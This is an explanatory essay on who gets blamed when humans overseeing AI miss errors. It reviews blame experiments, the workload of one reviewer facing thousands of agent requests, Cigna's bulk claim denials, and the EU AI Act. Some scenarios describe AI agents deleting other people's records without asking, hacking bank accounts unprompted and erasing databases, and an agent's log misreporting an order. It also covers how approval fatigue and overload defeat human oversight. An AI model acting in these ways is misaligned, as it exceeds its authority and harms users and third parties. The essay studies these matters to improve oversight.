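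The most useful experiment would use the same design as the missing one on nurse staffing, but also vary who chose the workload. Some participants would read that the radiologist had 40 scans that day, others that the hospital had assigned 160, and others that the radiologist had volunteered for 160 at extra pay. If the last two groups gave different answers, the reason for the workload would matter as well as its size.

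The researchers should tell one more group that the radiologist had asked for help that evening and the hospital had refused. Otherwise, people who read about the assigned scans may assume that the radiologist could have slowed down.

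## Experiments on blame for people who supervise AI

The radiologists in those experiments interpreted the scans themselves and used the AI as a second opinion. In other jobs, an AI now does the work and a person checks it for mistakes. When the person misses one, an observer could blame that person, the employer, the company that built the AI or the AI itself.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that people may wrongly hold a human responsible for an accident when that person had little control over the automated system involved. EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator."

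Elish developed the idea by studying several famous accidents and their news coverage. These cases can show that operators sometimes take the blame for a machine, but not how often, because an accident for which everyone blamed the manufacturer would be a poor example of the idea. The Überlingen collision doesn't fit the pattern well, because the court convicted Peter Nielsen's managers, though Nielsen was no longer alive to stand trial.

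*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), a conceptual paper, suggests why people might blame the nearest human. Observers can easily see an operator fail to step in, while the decisions that led up to that moment are harder to see. The operator may also be the easiest person to sue. The paper recommends asking whether the job demanded too much of the operator or gave them conflicting duties, which could help an overseer with an impossible workload defend themselves in court.

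Experiments can test parts of this idea. If it is right, people should blame a human more when the failure involves an AI than when it involves another person, even if the human could not have prevented the harm. If the human also shields others, blaming the human should reduce the blame on the developer or the employer.

Earlier research gave no strong reason to expect the human to take nearly all the blame. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 1,153 people in three studies about AI systems that made harmful decisions, and participants blamed both developers and users heavily. Perceived unfairness mainly affected blame for developers, and perceived harmfulness mainly affected blame for users. Neither had much effect on blame for the AI, which depended on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine. But Lima and colleagues describe users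 as those who deploy the systems, which seems closer to an employer than to someone the employer pays to check the results.

### Supervising a drone with one choice or six

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had people oversee a simulated delivery drone and then asked how responsible they felt. The 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos from the drone. On every flight, a problem such as bad weather or a broken camera set off an alarm. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

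Some participants could choose any of the six actions. For others, an AI had grayed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. On the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. On the last flight, every action led to a crash so that everyone would experience a failure. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

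People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. They also thought they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about the situation. This fits the idea that blame depends on capacity, since they had no alternative that could have saved the drone. They could reject the AI's only suggestion, but did so in only about 3% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing would not have solved the problem. A nurse with too many patients faces a similar choice between carrying on and walking off the ward.

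These participants felt less responsible but did not shift that responsibility to the developer, whose responsibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. It is less clear whether the AI's ratings changed. The paper's abstract reports no change, but its results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

Participants also couldn't rate the responsibility of the drone company, or of whoever decided to put a person in charge of a drone and give that person one button to press. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that the system's deployer or the overseer's organization might bear responsibility. Without a rating for either, the experiment can't show whether people who feel less responsible hold their employer more responsible.

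The participants were also judging themselves. Someone who had no choice knows it from experience, while a juror might see only that a person was watching the drone when it crashed. In the driving study by Flick and Schweitzer, unfavorable circumstances made people blame the situation for an accident they imagined having themselves, but not for a stranger's. The overseers could also admit responsibility without risking being fired or sued.

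Two choices made people feel as responsible as six did, so a company could give its reviewers "approve" and "reject" buttons and expect them to feel fully responsible, whether or not they had time to decide which to press. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer meaningless choices. They also found that the AI's restrictions improved people's decisions only when it left them a single action, and the human then added very little. They therefore question whether laws should require a human overseer in such cases.

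The experiment provides less evidence about workload. Everyone supervised one drone, dealt with one problem at a time and had the same seven seconds, so the only thing that reduced participants' control was having a single choice. An overseer with six good options and twenty drones would also lack control, but might feel it differently, because each drone on its own would seem like one they could have saved.

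### An AI teammate or a human one

Elish's idea is right only if people blame a human more because an AI is involved. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications together with either an AI system or a colleague. In the story, an internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake but did not identify which member made it.

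Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two. They imagined being the employee in some versions and judged someone else in others. The table gives the employee's average share, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Mistake | Employee | With an AI | With a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (302 people) | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
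| Falsified client information (602 people, with the next row) | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| Loans that clients couldn't afford (296 people) | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| Discriminatory lending (601 people, with the next row) | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| Discriminatory lending | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

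(For falsified information, Nyilasy and colleagues give a difference of 14.2 points in one place and averages that imply 13.2 in another. The smaller figure matches their other calculations.)

The employee's share of the blame was higher with an AI teammate every time, even when participants were judging themselves and had a motive to blame the AI. The effect was moderate. Blame was split almost evenly with a human colleague, as one would expect when nothing in the story distinguishes the two people, while the employee's share rose to between about a half and two-thirds with an AI.

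Participants could not assign any responsibility to the bank. They also had to divide a fixed total, so a bigger share for the employee doesn't show that anyone thought worse of the employee. Participants may instead have thought that the AI deserved less responsibility than a human colleague would.

The questions in the last three experiments added to the problem. The employee's share was the average of three sliders, one of which asked who should take most of the punishment. A bank can discipline an employee but can hardly discipline an AI, so someone who thought the two were equally at fault could reasonably have moved that slider toward the employee.

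The sliders may also have hidden the effect of a bad outcome. Falsifying clients' finances is much worse than mixing up file numbers, but the employee's share of responsibility was about the same for both. In the hospital study by Lea and colleagues, people held staff more responsible when the patient died. If participants here likewise held both team members more responsible for the worse mistake, the shares would not have changed.

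Nyilasy and colleagues attribute their effect to perceived autonomy, or how free each team member seemed to plan the work and make decisions. On a similar 100-point scale, the employee's share of autonomy was about 70 with an AI teammate and 53 with a colleague. Differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points that the AI added on average in that experiment. But the same people made both ratings in one sitting, so they may have first judged the employee responsible and then inferred that the employee had been free to act. The researchers found no sign that the effect arose because working with an AI threatened people's self-worth or because the AI seemed to lack a mind.

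If perceived autonomy is the right explanation, people hold the human responsible because they assume the human was free to question the AI and overrule it. They should then blame overloaded reviewers less when they learn about the limits on them, such as a bank allowing twenty seconds per application or forbidding the employee to reject more than a few. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing what happens when the human's role is tightly constrained, but they haven't yet done so. Their stories didn't state a time limit or how many loans the employee had to process.

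The experiments support the part of Elish's idea about the presence of an AI, but they don't test the part about limited control, because participants didn't know how much control the employee had. Some may have thought that checking the AI's work was the employee's job, in which case giving the employee a bigger share of the blame was not a mistake.

### Where blame for the AI goes

In real trials, a jury can't find an AI at fault because the law does not treat it as a person, so jurors who would like to blame the AI must assign the fault elsewhere. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where jurors assign it in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, using 199 American adults as mock jurors.

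Each juror judged two of four invented lawsuits. In one, an electronics dealer and a neighboring restaurant owner share a web server. The restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The agent finds the server full and deletes old records without asking. Most of them belong to the dealer, who loses $100,000 and sues the restaurant owner and the company behind the AI. The other three lawsuits involved a cloned voice that a scammer used in a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan that ended in kidney damage, and an unpublished novel that leaked through a chatbot.

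Jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that made it. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Jurors were more likely to blame the AI when the company had also contributed to the harm. They did so in almost 40% of judgments about the leaked novel and the deleted records, but in only 16% of judgments about the kidnapping and 10% of those about the diet, in which the company had not contributed.

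Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. For the leaked novel, three jurors had first given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One of them moved the AI's whole 15% to the company, raising its share to 55%. Another increased every share in proportion, to roughly 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and cut the company to 30%.

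The researchers counted how often the user or the victim ended up with noticeably more fault than they would under each of these two benchmarks. The table covers only judgments in which the AI originally received some fault.

| Who got extra fault | If the company should take it all (97 judgments) | If all shares should grow in proportion (95 judgments) |
|---|---|---|
| User only | 31 (32%) | 13 (14%) |
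| Victim only | 23 (24%) | 10 (11%) |
| Both | 17 (18%) | 3 (3%) |
| Neither | 26 (27%) | 69 (73%) |

In the bottom row of the middle column, the company generally took on all or nearly all of the AI's fault. In most of the other judgments it did not, and the user's share rose in 48 of the 97. But much of that increase came from jurors who kept the same proportions as before. By the stricter benchmark, jurors gave the user extra fault in 16 of 95 judgments. The counts don't show how much extra fault they gave.

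The fairer benchmark depends on how one thinks of the AI. If it is like an employee, the company should take all of the AI's fault, as employers do in law. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two together. If the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant, its share should be divided among the others in proportion to their fault, as American courts usually do. Jurors disagreed about this too. One wrote that when a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden," and another wanted the people and the company to share it.

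None of the users in these cases resembles an employed reviewer. The restaurant owner chose to use the AI for his own benefit, decided what to ask it and could have turned it off. An employed reviewer typically doesn't have these choices. The employer picks the system, sets the number of agents and profits from their work, and the reviewer may lose the job by refusing. Jurors who give the restaurant owner part of the AI's fault may believe that people who use a tool for their own purposes are responsible for what it does. If that is their reasoning, that share of the fault would fall on the reviewer's employer.

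Jurors in the study also had no chance to blame an employer, such as a hospital or bank, that buys an AI from a developer and assigns staff to check it. The company that Nguyen and colleagues call the deployer had both built the AI and offered it to the public.

Before dividing the fault, jurors answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so with reasonable effort. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, Nguyen and colleagues expected more fault for a party with both the duty and the ability to prevent the harm than for one with only one of them or neither. In the second round, the party the researchers ranked higher received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if each juror's percentages were shuffled at random. A reviewer whose impossible workload left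 them with the duty but not the ability should therefore receive less fault than one who had both. But the researchers told jurors in one line what each party could have done, while a real jury would hear two sides argue about it.

### Adding a negligent developer

Jurors in that study had to make the percentages add up to 100, but Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, let people rate everyone separately. In their main story, a man named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly." The AI hacks bank accounts without being told to, causing millions of dollars in losses. In another version, Brown tells it to break into the accounts.

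The researchers later added a developer to the scenario. In the version where Brown asked only for money, the developer had failed to test the AI's security adequately. In the version where he ordered the hacking, the developer had found in tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. A further experiment left the developer out and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the steps and a tool that carried them out. The table shows average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

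| Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown asks for money | 49.7 | 73.8 | Not in the story |
| Brown asks for money, developer didn't test adequately | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| Brown asks for money, AI has two components | 28.2 | 69.9 and 79.3 | Not in the story |
| Brown orders the hacking | 86.8 | 47.5 | Not in the story |
| Brown orders the hacking, developer ignored test results | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |

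Adding a negligent developer to the story lowered blame for Brown by 13 points when he had made an innocent request, but not at all when he had ordered the hacking. This resembles the older finding about accidents involving a negligent and an innocent person, in which only the innocent person was blamed less because the other had contributed to the harm.

Brown's blame fell even though the story with the developer also made him look worse. In that version, he left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, although according to the developer, users were supposed to watch it continuously and attentively. He was an overseer of sorts who had neglected that role for no good reason, and an average of 36 is low for such a person. If people always blamed the nearest human for a machine's failure, they should have given Brown far more than 36 and the developer far less than 82.

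The stories with and without the developer came from separate experiments with different participants, which weakens the comparison, and the fall in Brown's blame was only just statistically significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer affected blame for the human but not for the AI, whose rating fell by 5 points, but they found no significant difference between those two changes. Brown's starting rating of 50 is also uncertain, because in their first experiment, 50 people judged the same request for money and gave Brown an average of 45.

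The developer's negligence also may not be what reduced Brown's blame. Describing the AI as two components reduced it by 21 points, more than adding the developer did, although it added nobody who had done anything wrong. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over however many parties a story contains. Alternatively, both stories may have made Brown seem less able to predict what would happen. Ratings of how well he could have foreseen the hacking fell from 42 to 25 with the developer, and to 18 with the two components. Readers who learn that anticipating the failure would have taken expert testing, or who read a short explanation of how AI agents work, may realize how little an ordinary user could know.

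People blamed humans more than AIs for playing the same part. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, the AI told Brown to generate money quickly and he decided to hack the banks. His blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same decision. Participants rated each party separately, so this is better evidence than the bank experiments that people expect more of a human. It isn't evidence that people blame humans for what an AI decides, because Brown made the decision himself.

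### The employer in the story

None of these experiments varied how many AI systems a person supervised or how much time they had for each, and none let participants blame an employer for overloading the overseer. Faas and colleagues left the overseer's organization off the questionnaire, Nyilasy and colleagues offered a choice between two team members, and the users in the other studies were private individuals. The mock jurors who judged radiologists had no option to blame a hospital either. Other researchers may have run a suitable experiment, but these results alone can't settle whether people would blame the employer or the overseer.

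Research cited by Nguyen and colleagues gives some idea of how people might treat an employer. In work by Valerie Hans, jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, but were also more suspicious of the people suing. In an experiment based on publicized AI failures, describing a moral violation made people judge the AI's behavior as more wrong, but not that of the organization, programmers or users behind it. People apparently don't blame an organization just because its AI did something bad. They may need to hear what the organization itself did, as when they were told that the developer had skipped its tests.

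Hans found no support for a simple version of the theory that jurors blame an employer because it has more money than its employee. Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors adjust fault to control who pays. In the last round, they taught some jurors rules under which moving the percentages of fault slightly across a threshold could greatly change what the victim received, and a live calculator showed the resulting sums. Jurors crossed a threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments. They didn't know how much money each party had, so they had less temptation to adjust fault than they would in a case against a large bank and one of its clerks.

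Brown received less blame when the AI became two components, which complicates the design of the missing experiment. If one group reads about a reviewer alone and another about a reviewer whose employer assigned 200 agents, the second group may blame the reviewer less simply because the story includes another party. The employer therefore has to appear in every version. It could assign the reviewer five agents in one version and 200 in another, with the same missed error in both.

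## The workload of people who review many AI agents

In 2026, people who review AI agents approve or reject actions that agents ask permission to take, such as payments. They also read summaries of what agents did, check samples of finished work and respond to alerts. Many review agents they started themselves.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits for an agent, worked out a plan with it and reviewed its code afterward, but they rarely watched it work. Reviewing was hard because agents write so much code, and because people understand code less well if they didn't write it. When a developer asked for a correction, the agent might also change something else, so the developer had to read everything again. One developer still read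 and approved every line. Others took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct, or assuming that the agent had followed its plan.

If most developers take these shortcuts, the substitution test counts in favor of a reviewer who took one and missed an error. But the interviews covered only 17 people, which is too few to show what is normal, and 12 of them worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews also date from the summer of 2025. And these developers could largely decide how much work to give their agents, while a reviewer whose employer assigns the agents may have no say in the volume.

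### Two hundred agents and one reviewer

Suppose a company puts one reviewer in charge of 200 agents, and each agent asks for 30 approvals in an eight-hour shift. The reviewer gets 6,000 requests, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each one with no breaks. If a proper check takes 90 seconds, the reviewer can check 320 requests, about 5% of them. Checking all 6,000 would take 150 hours, so the company would need about 19 reviewers, or 22 if each took an hour of breaks.

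On these figures the workload is impossible, as it was for the nurse with 84 minutes of checks to do every hour. But the company would dispute the 90 seconds, because many requests may be trivial, such as asking to open a file. If nine out of ten requests need two seconds each and the rest need 90, the day's work comes to 64,800 seconds, which three people could do. One person still couldn't, but a company that is two reviewers short looks much less reckless than one that is 18 short. There seems to be no recognized minimum time for checking an agent's request, so the two sides would have to argue about it, as lawyers do about how fast a radiologist should read scans.

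Researchers have described the same problem without quantifying it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a possible failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce more reasoning, plans and actions than a person can follow. It also warns of "approval fatigue," in which people who keep getting requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

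That term may not help a reviewer who has to explain a missed error, since people in experiments gave little weight to tiredness. The figure of 4.8 seconds is a better defense because it applies whether or not the reviewer is tired.

### Reviewers who check and still miss the error

More time would not solve the whole problem, because people can check an agent's work and still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it contained a defect that made the automated checks fail, and on the remaining two it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, test it themselves and question the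 agent, and they moved on once the checks had passed and they were satisfied.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, but their confidence barely varied. In 79% of cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence on these tasks went from 4.17 to 4.09.

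In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did something beyond the required checks, but often it could not have exposed the defect. On one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not realize what it meant.

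These results would help a reviewer accused of missing an error, at least a hard one. On the task where only 8% of participants fixed the defect, another competent person would almost certainly have missed it too. But the results don't support a defense based on workload, because each participant was supervising one agent on one task and could have kept looking. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. An employer's lawyer could argue that a careful reviewer takes longer, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect.

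When something goes wrong, reviewers who wrongly believed their checks were working may also lack evidence that they asked for help, because they saw no reason to ask. The nurse with twelve patients, by contrast, phoned twice for help because she knew the ward was unsafe.

Seeing an agent fail seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, reviewers will be least prepared for a rare error by an agent that is usually right.

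A better display may not help reviewers much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants had the agent do three jobs at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Another was to order a pizza. One participant, who had added two side dishes to the order, read in the agent's log that all three items were in the cart and believed it, but only two were.

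The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, and a study of 12 people is too small to distinguish that from no improvement. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display were. An employer who saw only the gain in speed might give each reviewer more agents to review.

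### Checking a chosen share

A company that won't hire 19 reviewers can tell one reviewer to check only some of the requests. Suppose 12 of the 6,000 requests are harmful, and software that ranks requests by risk puts nine of those 12 among the riskiest 600. The table shows how many harmful requests reviewers would catch on average, first if a 90-second check always works and then if it works 40% of the time, which is close to the rate at which participants fixed silent defects.

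| Arrangement | Requests checked | Caught if checks always work | Caught if checks work 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, random sample | 320 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| One reviewer, random sample of the riskiest 600 | 320 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Two reviewers, all of the riskiest 600 | 600 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Nineteen reviewers, everything | 6,000 | 12 | 4.8 |

A good ranking of the requests makes a single reviewer far more useful. Hiring more reviewers solves the problem of volume, but it doesn't fix weak checks. In the last column, 19 full-time reviewers still miss more than half of the harmful requests.

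Sampling also changes the reviewer's duty. A reviewer told to check 320 randomly chosen requests has done the job by checking those 320 properly. If the harmful request was one of the other 5,680, whoever set the sample size is responsible for leaving it unchecked. That person is a named decision-maker, and a document probably records the decision.

But if the company only tells the reviewer to use good judgment about what to check, the reviewer has to defend those choices, as the nurse did, to people who already know which request caused the damage.

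If no agent can proceed until a person clicks "approve," a reviewer who has time to check only 320 of 6,000 requests must still approve the other 5,680 to keep the agents running. The company's log will then list all 6,000 approvals under that reviewer's name. If software instead releases the other 5,680 automatically under a written policy, the log can show which requests a person checked.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Elish's moral crumple zone describes who may get the blame afterward. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish between overseers who correct single outputs as they appear and overseers who look for patterns over days or weeks so that somebody can redesign the system. Random sampling is much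 better suited to looking for patterns. It would probably miss any one harmful request, but if 1% of requests contained the same mistake, a reviewer checking 320 a day would find about three a day.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Dhanorkar and colleagues mention serious failures by coding agents, including cases where Replit's agent erased databases, but don't say whether anyone blamed a reviewer. The closest precedent involves doctors and much simpler software.

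In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, called PxDx, compared each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for it. When a claim didn't match, the system sent it to a doctor to sign the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without seeing patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

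The 1.2-second figure comes from internal company documents that the reporters reviewed. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called it inaccurate but gave no other figure. Cigna says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

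Like the radiologist's keystrokes in the Burstein case, the 1.2 seconds measure how long the doctors spent, not how long they had. The number of claims per doctor is a better measure of workload. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that took about 40 hours, so the doctor might have been able to go more slowly. But even a doctor who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had less than ten seconds per claim. That is too little time to open and read a patient's file, so the workload was too large for the doctor to read the file for every claim.

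There is also evidence about who chose this system. Muney said having doctors review each denial would be an "administrative hassle" and would require hiring many more of them. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica the system was unfair to patients, but ProPublica doesn't say whether a doctor could have refused to sign or asked for more time.

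One patient's reaction fits the idea that knowing about the system changes whom people blame. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test, and the wording of the letter made him suspect that the doctor who signed it had taken little care. He did not yet know about PxDx. When ProPublica interviewed him about it, he criticized the company's policies and wondered why an insurer that wanted to care for patients would have them. He is only one person, though, and he may still have blamed the doctor just as much.

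In 2023, Cigna members in California sued two Cigna companies, with placeholders for 50 unidentified parties. They named no individual doctors, although ProPublica had published the names and totals of three. The members' lawyers argue that California law requires a licensed physician, not a computer, to decide whether care is medically necessary. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments" but denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

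In March 2025, federal judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits. He let the lawsuit continue on the claims that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and violated California's law against unfair business practices (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025).

By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the court to make October 29 the deadline for the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The trial was then scheduled for November 30, 2027. A similar lawsuit against Cigna, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

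The lawyers suing Cigna are using the speed of its doctors' reviews against the company, while lawyers in the reckless-reading suits used speed against a radiologist. That is encouraging for reviewers of AI agents, but it doesn't show that anyone has excused Cigna's doctors. The plaintiffs had good reasons to sue Cigna whatever they thought of its staff, because it had promised them coverage and kept the money. Their lawyers also accuse the doctors of "superficial rubber-stamping." The harm in this case was unpaid bills for tests that patients had already had. If a patient had died, the doctor who signed might have drawn more attention.

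### What the EU AI Act requires

The plaintiffs in the Cigna case can cite a law that requires a doctor to make the decision. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further and makes organizations responsible for whether the human overseer can do the job. Its two main provisions on this apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI that selects job applicants.

Article 14 is mostly about design, and requires developers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying on the AI too much, interpret its outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they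 need.

Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of agents per person. Article 14 comes closest. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the article generally requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organize their own resources.

A company with one reviewer for 6,000 requests could therefore say that it had appointed a trained person with the authority to stop any agent, and that staffing was up to the company. The reviewer's lawyer could answer that nobody can interpret or override an output they have had no time to read, and that 4.8 seconds per request is not the necessary support. The lawyer's argument seems better, because a reviewer needs time to use the powers in Article 14. But "necessary support" is vague, so it would be much harder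 to rely on as a staffing rule than a hospital policy of six patients per nurse.

Courts won't settle the matter soon. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on July 27 and delayed these obligations, which were due to apply from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Even then, many people who review agents won't be covered. For example, a company whose agents write its internal software is usually not using a high-risk system.

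The two articles put duties on developers and deployers, not on the employee who does the reviewing. That could help people see an overloaded reviewer's mistake as the organization's failure, but it doesn't stop an employer from firing the reviewer.

Researchers want organizations to do more than the law requires. Mitchell and colleagues ask deployers to rotate overseers and train them to recognize fatigue, which would help a tired reviewer but would not reduce the number of requests. Gaube and colleagues treat providing the time and resources for oversight as the organization's responsibility. A company could do that by setting its own limit, such as 320 checks per reviewer per shift, and having its software pause the agents when a reviewer reaches it. Reviewers would then not have to argue that 90 seconds per check is reasonable, because the company would already have agreed to it.
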